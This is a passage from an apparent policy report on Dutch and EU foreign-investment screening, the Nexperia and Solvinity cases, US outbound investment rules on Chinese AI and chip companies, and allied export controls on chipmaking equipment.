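The Investment Screening Bureau (BTI in Dutch), a unit of the economics ministry, reviews the deals. More than 95% of its screening in 2025 was under the Wet Vifo, according to *Kyndryl/Solvinity* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Houthoff. The caseload is small next to Britain's. Another law firm, Buren, counts 76 notifications in 2025, none of which led to a prohibition, and one prohibition in 2024. Even a ban may not be final, since the ministry turned an earlier Wet Vifo ban into a conditional approval after an objection, according to *The Solvinity Ban*, a critique by the Dutch legal consultancy ICTRecht.

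Some sectors have their own screening rules, which apply instead of the Wet Vifo. Chapter 14a of the Telecommunications Act, usually called the WOZT, has covered telecoms since 2020. Its definition of a telecoms company includes web hosts and data centres. Work on the law began after the Mexican company América Móvil bid for the Dutch operator KPN in 2013, so China was not the original concern.

The Goods Availability Act of 1952 lets a minister order the owner of goods to keep them available in preparation for an emergency, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains. It is not a takeover law, and no minister had used it before the Nexperia case.

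| Law | What it covers | What the minister must find | The case here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet Vifo, 2023 | Purchases of vital providers, business campuses and sensitive-technology firms | A risk to national security | Neither |
| Telecommunications Act, chapter 14a, 2020 | Purchases that bring significant influence in telecoms, including hosting | A threat to the public interest | Solvinity |
| Goods Availability Act, 1952 | Owners of goods that an emergency might make scarce | A need to keep the goods available | Nexperia |

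### What EU law requires and forbids

The EU's 2019 screening regulation required governments to tell each other and the European Commission about the investments they were screening, and let the others comment. Each member still decided whether to screen at all and whether to approve each investment. The replacement, Regulation 2026/1386, requires every member to screen but leaves the decisions on individual investments to them. The Council adopted it on 8 June 2026, and it entered into force on 16 July, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The New Foreign Investment Screening Regulation* (2026). Members have until 17 January 2028 to comply.

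Every member will then need a screening system with a common minimum scope. Agence Europe's *EU Council approves new framework on screening foreign direct investments* (2026) lists artificial intelligence and digital infrastructure in that scope, alongside military and dual-use goods, critical raw materials, energy and transport. The new rules also cover foreign investors who buy through a subsidiary inside the EU. Paul, Weiss' *The new EU FDI screening regulation* notes that governments may screen more widely than the minimum. By 2028 all 27 members will have to be able to review the purchase of an AI developer, but each government keeps the final decision, so they could reach different answers about the same buyer.

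EU law also limits which acquisitions a government may block. In *Xella*, a 2023 judgment, the EU's Court of Justice struck down a Hungarian ban on the purchase of a sand-extraction company. ICTRecht draws four conditions from the judgment: the threat must be real and serious enough to endanger a fundamental interest of society, the criteria must be precise and known beforehand, a court must be able to review the decision, and there must be no milder measure that would achieve the aim. Keeping a company in national hands for economic reasons does not justify a ban. The outcome of the Solvinity case depends on these conditions.

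### Nexperia: from the order to the lawsuits

Nexperia makes simple chips in enormous numbers, mostly diodes and transistors for cars and consumer electronics. Wingtech took control of it in 2019, too early for the Wet Vifo to cover the deal. The bureau did use the law's look-back power to review a smaller deal, Nexperia's purchase of the Dutch start-up Nowi, which it cleared in 2023.

In December 2024 BIS put Wingtech on its Entity List. The listing did not automatically apply to Nexperia, which Wingtech wholly owned, because Nexperia was a separate legal entity. The Affiliates Rule of 29 September 2025 extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed company, so Nexperia faced losing access to controlled American technology.

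On 30 September the economics minister, Vincent Karremans, issued an order under the Goods Availability Act. For one year Nexperia could not change its assets, intellectual property, business activities or staff without his approval. He could block or reverse company decisions he thought harmful to Nexperia's future as a Dutch and European business, but normal production could continue, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025).

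On 1 October senior Nexperia executives took their complaints about the chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, to the Enterprise Chamber, the division of the Amsterdam appeal court that deals with disputes inside companies. The judges found "well founded reasons to doubt" how Zhang was running the company, as reported in Dutch News' *Minister to brief parliament on “historic” takeover at Nexperia* (2025). They suspended him the same day, so he lost the job through the court rather than the minister's order. On 7 October, after a hearing, they confirmed the suspension, appointed an outside director with a deciding vote, and placed nearly all of Wingtech's shares under a custodian.

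China's commerce ministry retaliated on 4 October by barring Nexperia's Chinese subsidiary and its subcontractors from exporting certain finished products. The Dutch public did not hear about the minister's order until 12 October.

The export block hurt because Nexperia's production crosses borders. Its European plants make wafers, the silicon discs that hold the chips, and a plant in Dongguan, China, cuts, packages and tests many of them. About 70% of shipments came from Dongguan before the dispute, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). The chips cost very little, but carmakers cannot finish a car without them, and qualifying a substitute takes time. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico and cut output in the United States and Canada. In late October, the Dutch managers also stopped sending wafers to Dongguan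 in a quarrel over payment.

The United States and China did much to end the acute phase. After President Trump met Xi Jinping on 30 October, the White House announced that Nexperia's Chinese plants would resume shipments, and China began granting exemptions for civilian use. BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule on 10 November as part of the same trade truce. Karremans suspended the Dutch order on 19 November after talks in Beijing. He called China's steps on chip supply "a show of goodwill" in the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025).

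Karremans's decision left the court's measures in place, and the company remained split. Nexperia said it could not restore its full supply chain without more cooperation from its Chinese units (Saha 2025, *Dutch government lifts emergency controls on Nexperia*). In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a formal investigation of the company and kept Zhang suspended. Meanwhile, the Chinese side found other wafers and restarted the Dongguan plant. In July, China said both governments would encourage the companies to settle (Wang 2026, *China, Netherlands urge Nexperia talks as Wingtech warns of 1H loss*).

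Wingtech and Nexperia have sued each other instead. Wingtech wants 8 billion yuan (about $1.1 billion) from Nexperia and others for carrying out Dutch measures it considers discriminatory, according to China Daily's *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia* (2026). In September, Yicai Global's *Wingtech Secures Freeze on Dutch Chipmaker Nexperia’s China Assets Amid Control Battle* (2026) reported that a Dongguan court had frozen 2.1 billion yuan of assets in Wingtech's favour. Li (2026), in *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, describes Nexperia's $2 billion claim against Wingtech and three other defendants for allegedly building a competing supply chain in China. Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet, reports in *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026) that the other three are Zhang and two of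 Nexperia's own Chinese entities, and that Wingtech rejects all the allegations.

By mid-November 2026 a Dutch court had ordered Wingtech not to interfere, and the court-appointed officials were asking investors about buying a majority or minority stake in Nexperia, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech accuses the officials of proposing to separate the Chinese operations from the rest of the group. They deny planning to divide the group, though the two parts already run separate supply chains.

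The Affiliates Rule, which set the deadline, is suspended until 10 January 2027. Unless BIS extends the suspension, Nexperia's ownership will matter again under US rules in five weeks. Custody of the shares may not exempt the company, since Wingtech remains the owner.

### Did Washington prompt the Dutch move?

The Dutch order came one day after the American rule, which is enough to make the suspicion reasonable. The Enterprise Chamber's published decision contains better evidence. It cites a Dutch government record of a meeting on 12 June 2025, in which American officials called the Chinese owner's continued role as chief executive a problem and said that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace Zhang to qualify for an exemption from the coming rule. The United States therefore wanted a particular result, told the Dutch government what it was, and had a penalty ready, which is most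 of what a researcher needs to establish coercion.

Karremans denies acting under American pressure. The government instead cited "recent and acute signals of serious governance shortcomings", which it said put at risk technological knowledge and capabilities that it wanted to keep in Europe. Much of this has independent support in the court's decision, which describes a conflict of interest. Zhang pressed Nexperia to order far more wafers than it needed from WingSkySemi, a struggling Shanghai chip factory that he also controlled. When executives objected, Zhang withdrew their authority over the company's bank accounts and gave it to others. Nexperia's own managers brought these complaints, and a Dutch court might well have suspended a chief executive over them even without the Entity List.

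The two governments also wanted different things. The Americans wanted a new chief executive. The Dutch minister's order froze assets and personnel, which protected the executives who had fallen out with Zhang from dismissal, but it left the judges to decide whether to remove him. The June record contains no request to use the Goods Availability Act.

Most likely, the American rule made the intervention urgent and the conduct at Nexperia provided the grounds for it. Nexperia was about to lose American technology because of its owner, and that owner was moving business to a Shanghai firm, so the Dutch government had two reasons to act in the same week. The record does not establish either that Washington ordered the intervention or that the timing was a coincidence. Later events fit a mixed motive. The minister's order lasted nine days longer than the American rule, and Karremans attributed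 its suspension to China's behaviour. The court's measures have now lasted more than a year beyond the American rule.

China's retaliation hurt the Netherlands and Europe's carmakers, and the United States then traded away the rule that had made the matter urgent. The Netherlands, a middle power, had very little say in the timing of either decision.

### Solvinity: why an American buyer raised alarm

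In November 2025 Kyndryl, an IT services company that IBM spun off in 2021, agreed to buy Solvinity for roughly €100 million. Solvinity runs the platform beneath DigiD, the login that Dutch residents use for taxes, pensions and healthcare. It also hosts the government's digital mailbox for citizens and works for the justice ministry. A government agency, Logius, manages DigiD itself, and the platform is in a government data centre.

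The alarm had two sources. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets US authorities demand data from American companies wherever it is stored, so ownership by Kyndryl could have exposed Dutch identity data to American requests. A US president could also use sanctions to make an American owner stop serving a Dutch ministry. ICTRecht considers the sanctions argument more concrete, because the Trump administration had already sanctioned the prosecutor and judges of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. Kyndryl tried to reassure parliament but could promise only to do its best, according to Nieuws.nl's *Solvinity-verkoop* (2026).

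The state's own lawyers took the risk seriously, and in February 2026 the government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that Solvinity would come within reach of certain American laws if Kyndryl bought it. In the house, 141 of the 150 members voted against renewing the DigiD contract if the sale went through. Campaigners sued to stop the renewal but lost, because the judge accepted that DigiD could not do without Solvinity, its host. Techzine's *Court rules Solvinity can keep maintaining Dutch digital identity platform* reports that the state estimated a responsible switch would take six to eight months, and that the contract was due to expire on 6 August. Logius renewed it on 6 May, until August 2028 at the latest.

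### How the government blocked the deal

Kyndryl and Solvinity had not planned to notify the deal, but did so on 21 November 2025, after the screening bureau answered a request for consultation. The competition authority had no objection, but the bureau advised a complete prohibition. Willemijn Aerdts, the state secretary for the digital economy, imposed one on 25 May 2026 after hearing that the parties were about to close the deal. Cleary Gottlieb's *Dutch Government Blocks Kyndryl’s Acquisition of Solvinity in First-Ever Telecom FDI Prohibition* (2026) notes that it was the first prohibition under the telecoms regime, and CSIS's *The Kyndryl-Solvinity Case* describes it as the bureau's first block of an American buyer.

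Aerdts told parliament that the review was "country-neutral" and that the Netherlands valued American technology companies. The letter gave no specific reason for the ban (Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat*, 2026). Aerdts refused to publish the bureau's advice and offered members a confidential briefing (Aerdts, *Antwoord van staatssecretaris Aerdts*, 2026). Kyndryl complained of "politicization" in its *Media statement* (2026).

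The government kept its reasons for the ban secret, but ICTRecht guessed that it might have relied on Kyndryl's own troubles. In February 2026 the company failed to file its quarterly report on time, its chief financial officer and two other senior officers left, and its shares lost 55% of their value. A ban on those grounds would have applied to one badly run company and avoided a dispute with Washington.

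The court case showed that American jurisdiction was one of the grounds. According to Houthoff, Aerdts reasoned that US laws that apply abroad gave Kyndryl close ties to the United States or put it under American influence. Such ties or influence are one of the risk characteristics the telecoms law requires before a minister can ban a buyer.

In 2023 the Rotterdam District Court accepted similar reasoning about China when it upheld a ban on Huawei and ZTE equipment in critical parts of T-Mobile's Dutch network, partly because Chinese law can oblige Huawei to help the intelligence services. ICTRecht, writing before Aerdts's grounds were known, concluded from the ruling that Dutch telecoms law recognises a foreign law compelling cooperation with intelligence services as a security risk. Aerdts's reasoning about Kyndryl comes close to applying that principle to the United States. The parallel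 is incomplete, because the court also relied on China's offensive cyber programme against the Netherlands, and Aerdts made no comparable public accusation against the United States.

The telecoms law was not written for China, but Dutch officials and courts learned to think about foreign legal compulsion largely through Chinese cases. Neither that law nor the Wet Vifo exempts allies, whereas the US law FIRRMA created a category of favoured countries. An American campaign to spread screening laws has therefore given allies powers they can also use on American companies, or encouraged them to strengthen such powers.

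### The case against the ban

The main objection is that the risk is too general. The CLOUD Act and US sanctions bind every American company, and the Dutch government already runs on Microsoft software. Kyndryl itself is helping to rebuild the defence ministry's IT. ICTRecht argues that if American jurisdiction is tolerable there, it can hardly be a sufficiently serious threat at Solvinity.

Aerdts answered that a contract differs from control of a company. Houthoff reports that the judge likewise gave no weight to the defence project, because the ministry will own the two data centres that Kyndryl's consortium is building. Aerdts's answer is legally sound, since the statute covers acquisitions and gives the minister no power over ordinary procurement. It does less to address the underlying worry, because an American contractor that holds Dutch data is also subject to the CLOUD Act. The ban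 therefore left open a much larger route to the data than the one it closed.

On 14 July the Rotterdam court refused to suspend the ban, finding no urgency. It thought Aerdts could reasonably see a threat to the public interest, but told the ministry to examine milder measures, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Dutch court rejects request to suspend prohibition on public interest concerns*. It also criticised the ministry for trying to withhold too much information and made it pay the other parties' costs. As a milder measure, the judge suggested encrypting all the data and giving the key to the government or a third party. An American order to Kyndryl would then produce only unreadable files. Encryption would do little about sanctions, though, because a company forced to withdraw its service can do so without reading the data.

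Kyndryl abandoned the acquisition in August. Techzine's *Kyndryl abandons Solvinity acquisition, but case not yet closed* cites its quarterly filing, which treats the deal as over. Solvinity and its majority shareholder, Host Lux, continued with their objection. Telecompaper's *Dutch govt upholds veto on Solvinity sale to Kyndryl after owner's appeal* reports that Aerdts rejected it in October, saying that further research had led to the same conclusion. On 3 December 2026 Aerdts told parliament that the company behind Solvinity had appealed.

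Washington's response was mild at first. The American ambassador acknowledged "legitimate security concerns", although CSIS describes considerable fear of retaliation. The appeal may matter more to other European governments than to Kyndryl. If it reaches the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for such cases, the tribunal would in principle have to refer unresolved questions of EU law to the Court of Justice. ICTRecht expects this would be the Court of Justice's first ruling on a national investment ban in digital infrastructure, and the ruling would also determine how far other member states could go in blocking American buyers.

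## Outbound investment: a US rule few allies have adopted

The laws in the last two sections screen foreign money coming into a country. The United States also restricts its own investors' money going out, and so far it is almost alone in doing so. Since January 2025, Americans have had to report some investments in Chinese AI and chip companies and have been barred from others. Congress has told the government to encourage similar programmes abroad, much as it did for inbound screening in 2018. The EU has responded by asking its members for information, and Japan rewrote its investment law in 2026 without adding an outbound ban.

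Outbound investment rules are meant to fill a gap in export controls. US Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), the regulation that set up the programme, describes the "intangible benefits" that come with American money, including managerial help, access to talent and better standing with later investors. A Chinese start-up can gain all of these from an American venture fund without any controlled product crossing a border.

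### From a dropped proposal to a statute

Congress considered outbound rules while drafting FIRRMA, the 2018 law that widened screening of inbound investment. Lawmakers diluted or dropped the idea, partly under pressure from business, and tightened export controls instead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026). President Biden revived the idea with an executive order on 9 August 2023. The order named three sectors (semiconductors, quantum technology and AI) and one "country of concern", China, including Hong Kong and Macau. The Treasury's rule took effect on 2 January 2025, eighteen days before Biden left office.

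The US outbound investment programme began under a presidential order, which the next president could easily have cancelled. The Trump administration reviewed the programme and kept it, and on 18 December 2025 Congress put it into statute for seven years with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act. The act adds high-performance computing, supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the covered sectors, and Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela to the covered countries. The programme's budget is less certain, because Congress authorised up to $150 million but the Treasury had asked for less than $10 million and seven new staff, according to Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026).

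On 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed a much broader rule to carry out the act. Comments close on 7 December, and the act requires a final version by 13 March 2027. Less than a year before the proposal, BIS had suspended its Affiliates Rule for the sake of the trade truce with China, so the outbound programme has proved more durable than that rule.

### What the rule forbids

No official reviews deals one by one under the programme, so its common nickname, "reverse CFIUS", is misleading. Investors work out for themselves which category a deal falls into, then either notify the Treasury or abandon the deal. The Treasury can later impose penalties and force the sale of a prohibited investment.

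For chips, the rule bans investment in Chinese companies that develop chip-design software, make the main equipment used in chip factories, or produce advanced chips, such as logic chips at 16/14 nanometres or below. Investment in makers of simpler chips requires only a notification. The rule also bans nearly all investment in quantum computing. For AI, how it treats an investment depends on the system's purpose and the number of computing operations used to train it.

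| What the Chinese company develops | Rule in force since January 2025 | Proposal of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use only, or intended for it | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| AI trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or 10²⁴ if mainly on biological sequence data | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Other AI trained with more than 10²³ operations, or intended for uses such as cyber security or controlling robots | Notify | Forbidden |
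| Any other AI system | No duty | Forbidden |

Suppose a Californian venture fund wants to buy 8% of a Beijing start-up that trains general-purpose language models. The fund is a "US person" because it is organised under American law. The start-up is a "covered foreign person" because it is headquartered in China and develops AI. The purchase is a covered transaction because the rule in force sets no minimum size for buying shares directly in a private company.

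Whether the fund may invest then depends on how much computation the start-up used to train its latest model. If it used 10,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, the cluster performed 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and passed the 10²⁵ limit after about 29 days. A 60-day training run comes to roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the fund may not invest. With 1,000 chips, the same run comes to 2 × 10²⁴, and the fund may invest if it notifies the Treasury within 30 days of closing. If the start-up had trained that smaller model mainly on DNA or protein sequences, the lower biological limit would apply and the fund could not invest. Even 50 such chips would just pass the notification threshold in 60 days.

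The fund cannot avoid the rule by not asking, because "knowledge" includes having reason to know. If the start-up is on the Entity List, the deal is forbidden even if it would otherwise only require notification. Moving the deal offshore does not help much. An American parent must take all reasonable steps to stop a foreign company it controls from making a forbidden investment. An American director of an independent foreign fund may not approve one, though the fund can go ahead if the director stays out of the decision. A Chinese retailer that adapts someone else's model purely for internal use generally does not count as a developer.

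Under the October proposal, the fund would not need to calculate whether a model crosses a computing threshold. According to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026), the ban would cover companies developing any AI system, which the proposal calls a "super intelligence system", as well as much of biotechnology. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) attributes the change to the pace of the technology, which has made it impossible to identify advanced models with a single computing benchmark. This is awkward for governments considering copying the American rule, because an ally that had adopted the 2024 thresholds would have had to start rewriting them within two years.

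### Where the allies stand

The European Commission has gone furthest, but only by issuing a Recommendation, which does not bind member states. It was issued in January 2025, the month the American rule took effect, and covers the same three sectors as Biden's order. According to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026), it asked member states to review their investors' deals in those sectors since 1 January 2021, send a progress report by 15 July 2025 and send a full report by 30 June 2026. The Commission would then assess whether a policy was needed.

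Member states sent in the interim reports. Dechert calls progress towards an EU mechanism gradual and points to the member states' main responsibility for investment policy. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the same division of powers did not stop the EU from making inbound screening compulsory in June 2026. According to European Interest's *Commission’s Recommendation calls on Member States to review the outbound investments*, the Commission said it was cautious because it needed to understand the risks first. The European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, sees a gap in the EU's defences because technology and skills can leak through investment, but it hoped the monitoring would show how big the problem was, "if a problem at all".

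Britain's position is less clear. Edmonstone's September 2024 comparison of economic security policies lists reforms to the National Security and Investment Act as Britain's outbound measure and says the new Labour government had proposed screening outbound investment. But the act gives ministers power over particular acquisitions. It does not list activities abroad that British investors may not fund, and filing is compulsory only above 25%, more than many venture investors buy. A British investor would not have had to file for a stake like the fund's 8% holding in Beijing.

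For South Korea, Edmonstone lists the Act on Protection of Industrial Technology. Bauerle Danzman, interviewed with Yeo, describes the law as a way to review foreign purchases of Korean firms that hold designated "national core technology". It is meant to keep existing Korean technology at home, whereas the American programme also stops investors from financing technology that a Chinese company develops itself. Edmonstone leaves the entries for Japan and Australia blank. None of the four main changes in Japan's 2026 overhaul of its investment law concerned outbound investment.

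### Do the reasons for not following hold up?

Bauerle Danzman predicted in 2024 that Japan and South Korea were unlikely to adopt robust outbound restrictions, because their companies lack large home markets and so must expand abroad to stay competitive, and because neither country has a venture capital market close to the size of America's.

The expansion argument is strongest for manufacturers. The American rule covers new factories and joint ventures as well as share purchases, so a Japanese version could stop a toolmaker from building a plant in China. Samsung and SK Hynix already make memory chips there. A Korean version might spare their existing plants, because the American rule exempts certain transactions between a parent company and its subsidiary, but it could block new plants whose chips passed the rule's thresholds. The argument is much weaker for AI. Japan or South Korea could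 ban investment in Chinese developers of large AI models and leave chip factories alone, at little cost to their exporters. The cost to manufacturers therefore cannot explain why neither country has adopted even that narrow version.

The venture capital argument better explains why so few allies have adopted the rule, and the limited figures available are consistent with it. According to the US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), the programme received about 100 notifications in its first 21 months. That is fewer than five a month in the world's largest venture market, and about a sixth of the rate at which CFIUS receives inbound filings. A Japanese or Korean office using the same thresholds would presumably see very few deals. However, the count leaves out every investment that the ban stopped or that investors dropped, which may be where the programme has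 most of its effect. Comparable figures for allied investors are scarce, which is why the European Commission asked member states to review investments going back to 2021.

The two reasons also conflict. If a country's investors put little money into Chinese technology, a ban would achieve little but also cost little, so a government that shared Washington's view of the threat might adopt one anyway, as a signal or to close off a route for other investors' money. The more likely explanation seems to be that allied governments do not see this threat as their own. When a Chinese company buys a chip factory in Wales, Britain bears the loss directly, whereas any harm from a British fund backing a Chinese laboratory is indirect, years away and shared with every other country.

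### What inbound screening had in its favour

Competition helped to spread inbound screening, since no country wanted the buyers its neighbours had turned away, but it discourages outbound rules. If a country's neighbours all forbid their investors to fund Chinese AI, its own investors can make those deals instead, which gives it a reason not to adopt the same ban. The Congressional Research Service reports that American business groups worried that foreign firms would take the deals they had to give up. Rhodium Group says the Treasury is concerned that, in biotechnology, European drug companies can buy into Chinese research while American ones cannot.

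The United States has also not coerced allies into adopting outbound investment rules so far. It could claim jurisdiction over chipmaking machines built in the Netherlands because they contained chips made with American tools. It has no similar basis for jurisdiction over a Japanese fund investing yen, so the programme has to apply to US persons instead. The COINS Act authorises sanctions on some Chinese companies, which would deter many allied investors, but these sanctions isolate particular companies and do not require an ally to pass a law.

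Adopting similar rules also brought little reward. The US Treasury can exempt certain transactions involving people from a country it designates, after considering whether that country addresses similar outbound risks. Its programme page sets out the criteria but lists no country that has met them. The exemption is also less attractive than the excepted status that CFIUS offers, which gives British investors easier access to the American market. The outbound exemption mainly relieves Americans of a restriction that their own government imposed.

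Learning and emulation both require an example to follow. By the time Britain passed its investment screening law, many rich democracies already had one and CFIUS had decades of practice. The US outbound programme has existed for less than two years, and there is no public evidence yet that it has slowed any Chinese developer. A government that declines to adopt one is doing the same as nearly all its peers. The European review takes its list of sectors from the US programme, but it is an attempt to learn from Europe's own deals rather than the American experience, and it could end with the finding that no law is needed.

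### Raising money for AI across borders

Because few allies have adopted the US rule, a Chinese AI developer that cannot take American money can still take most European, Japanese and British money. How much that helps depends on what American investors were contributing. Capital is easy to replace, but if the Treasury is right that the investors' contacts and reputation matter more, a smaller allied fund replaces only part of what the company lost.

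The American rule reaches some allied funds through private contracts. An American pension fund can breach the rule by investing in a foreign venture fund that it knows is likely to invest in Chinese chip, quantum or AI companies, if the venture fund then makes a forbidden investment. The rule exempts stakes of $2 million or less and investors who obtain certain contractual assurances. A London fund that wants American money therefore has a good reason to promise to keep that money out of Chinese AI, even though no British law requires it. The rule gives funds with no American investors or managers no reason to make this promise.

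American executives at foreign companies must already keep out of prohibited deals. The October proposal would also require them to report any notifiable deal they knowingly direct. Rhodium Group notes the concern that this makes Americans a liability to foreign employers.

The proposal could also affect AI companies based in allied countries. The American venture firm Benchmark invested in Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that had moved its legal home to Singapore, and the Treasury struggled to justify its review of the deal. The proposal would cover companies that move this way by considering where a company does most of its business and whether a Chinese person can direct its management. Rhodium Group interprets "Chinese person" to include individual Chinese citizens. Under that interpretation, an AI start-up in London or Amsterdam could lose access to American investors because its controlling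 founder is a Chinese citizen, even if it does all its work in Europe.

That would give allied governments a reason to want the exemption, which they have had little use for so far. *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, notes that the new rules would not be retroactive, so the pressure would build only with new funding rounds. Rhodium Group expects Washington to also push partners towards matching rules, using the broad economic security clauses in its recent trade deals. China is building up its own outbound controls too, so a founder who leaves China for Singapore or Europe may need to satisfy both Beijing and the Treasury.

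## Chipmaking tools: the Dutch and Japanese controls since 2023

Controls on chipmaking machines spread to US allies much faster than the American limits on outbound investment, which few allies have copied. The United States imposed its machine controls in October 2022, and within a year Japan and the Netherlands had their own control lists, even though these threatened their own exporters. In 2024 China accounted for 44% of sales at Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest toolmaker, and 36% at the Dutch firm ASML, according to TrendForce (2025).

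The United States, the Netherlands and Japan now restrict roughly the same advanced machines. They still differ over which Chinese companies may buy the rest, and over who may repair the machines China already has.

### Who makes the machines

A factory builds up a chip in layers. For each layer it deposits a thin film on a silicon wafer, prints a pattern on it with light (lithography), etches away the unwanted material, then cleans and inspects the result. This takes more than a hundred different machines. Five companies make most of them: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States, ASML of the Netherlands, and Tokyo Electron of Japan. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the US House's bipartisan Select Committee on the CCP, cites estimates that these companies hold 80–85% of the world market. The committee obtained sales records from all five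 for the report.

ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns on leading AI chips. The next best machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, and the most precise of these, called immersion DUV machines, shine it through a film of water. A factory without EUV can still make fine patterns by splitting each one over several DUV exposures, with extra etching and deposition in between. Castellano (2026), in *China's Semiconductor Equipment Companies Gain Share Despite U.S. Sanctions*, estimates that a plant processing 50,000 wafers a month needs 10 immersion machines and 125 etching machines for chips of the 28-nanometre generation, but 20 immersion machines and 350 etching machines for the more advanced 7-nanometre generation if it has no EUV.

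Denying China EUV machines increases its demand for etching and deposition tools, which Tokyo Electron sells in competition with Applied Materials and Lam Research. ASML has no American rival in lithography, and its Japanese rivals, Canon and Nikon, mostly sell older types of machine. The United States needed Dutch cooperation because only ASML could supply the best lithography machines, and Japanese cooperation because Japanese firms could supply many of the tools that American firms were about to withhold.

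### From one cancelled sale to the controls of October 2022

The Dutch restrictions began in July 2019, when the first Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government to cancel a licence for the sale of an EUV machine to SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) recounts that American officials reportedly showed Dutch leaders classified intelligence about the dangers. In October 2020 an internal Dutch defence ministry memo concluded that continued exports of advanced chip technology would make it more likely that a NATO country would one day have to defend itself against advanced weapons. The memo also mentioned an "emphatic appeal" from the United States not to export EUV. By then Dutch officials had accepted the security argument themselves,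 though they had heard much of it from Washington.

BIS put SMIC on its Entity List in December 2020, but applied a presumption of refusal only to licences for equipment "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres or below. Between January 2021 and December 2024, one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC or its affiliates. BIS approved 110 and refused 22, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP, and the rest were pending or sent back.

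On 7 October 2022 BIS went much further without waiting for the allies. It added high-performance chips and the equipment to make them to its control list. It also required licences for exports to any Chinese factory that produced advanced chips, which it defined as logic chips at 16 nanometres or below, DRAM (working memory) at 18 nanometres or below, and NAND (storage) with at least 128 layers. Finally, it required American citizens and companies to get a licence for any support they gave such a factory, even if the goods involved had no American content. One US official told Reuters that the controls "will lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us".

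### The January 2023 understanding and the allied lists

In January 2023 officials from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding, but they have never published its terms. Japan and the Netherlands both announced new controls that March. Japan's took effect in July and covered 23 types of machine, including cleaning, deposition and etching equipment. The Dutch rule took effect in September and required licences for ASML's most advanced immersion machines, the NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i.

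Japan had its own reasons to agree. Its 2022 National Security Strategy already recommended stronger export controls. Japan had also faced American pressure before. Its modern export control system dates from 1987, when US intelligence discovered that Toshiba Machine had sold the Soviet Union milling machines for submarine propellers.

Chinese factories stockpiled equipment between the announcement and enforcement of the controls. Allen and Goldston cite a Financial Times analysis of customs data showing that China's imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023. Most came from the Netherlands and Japan.

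BIS moved first again in October 2023, when it extended its controls to two older ASML immersion machines, the NXT:1970i and 1980i. Both countries set their thresholds by overlay, a measure of how accurately a machine lines up one layer with the next. The Dutch list covered machines with an overlay of 1.5 nanometres or less, and the American addition covered those between 1.5 and 2.4, so BIS evidently wrote it to fit the Dutch list. The American requirement applied only to sales to advanced Chinese factories, and BIS would give up its claim to control exports of the Dutch machines if the Netherlands controlled them itself.

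The Netherlands did so in September 2024. Trade minister Reinette Klever said she had decided "for reasons of security". Given the terms BIS had set, this change looks more like coercion than the 2023 list does.

| Period | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to September 2023 | Controls on advanced chips, tools and support by Americans | Licences for the three most advanced immersion machines | Licences for 23 types of tool |
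| October 2023 to September 2024 | Adds two older immersion machines for advanced factories | Adds the same two machines | Adds certain electron microscopes and technology for a new type of transistor |
| December 2024 to April 2025 | Adds 140 names to the Entity List and a product rule for foreign-made tools | Adds measuring and testing equipment and some software | Proposes 21 more items, including advanced chipmaking tools |

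The United States has not substantively updated its controls on chips or chipmaking equipment since December 2024, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. It has, however, issued narrower orders. In spring 2026 it told toolmakers to stop certain shipments to Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, Castellano reports.

### What each government may control

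Allen and Goldston sort export control powers into four kinds and compare how far the United States and its allies can use each.

| What the government controls | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed goods | Yes, including for China alone and for some goods made abroad | Yes, including items it adds itself | Yes, including items it adds itself |
| Named buyers | Entity List | No equivalent | Only buyers linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses |
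| End uses of unlisted goods | Weapons of mass destruction, and advanced chip production in China | Weapons of mass destruction, some military uses and cyber surveillance | Weapons of mass destruction and some military uses |
| Services and citizens' conduct | Includes support for advanced chip production in China | Weapons of mass destruction and some military uses | Weapons of mass destruction |

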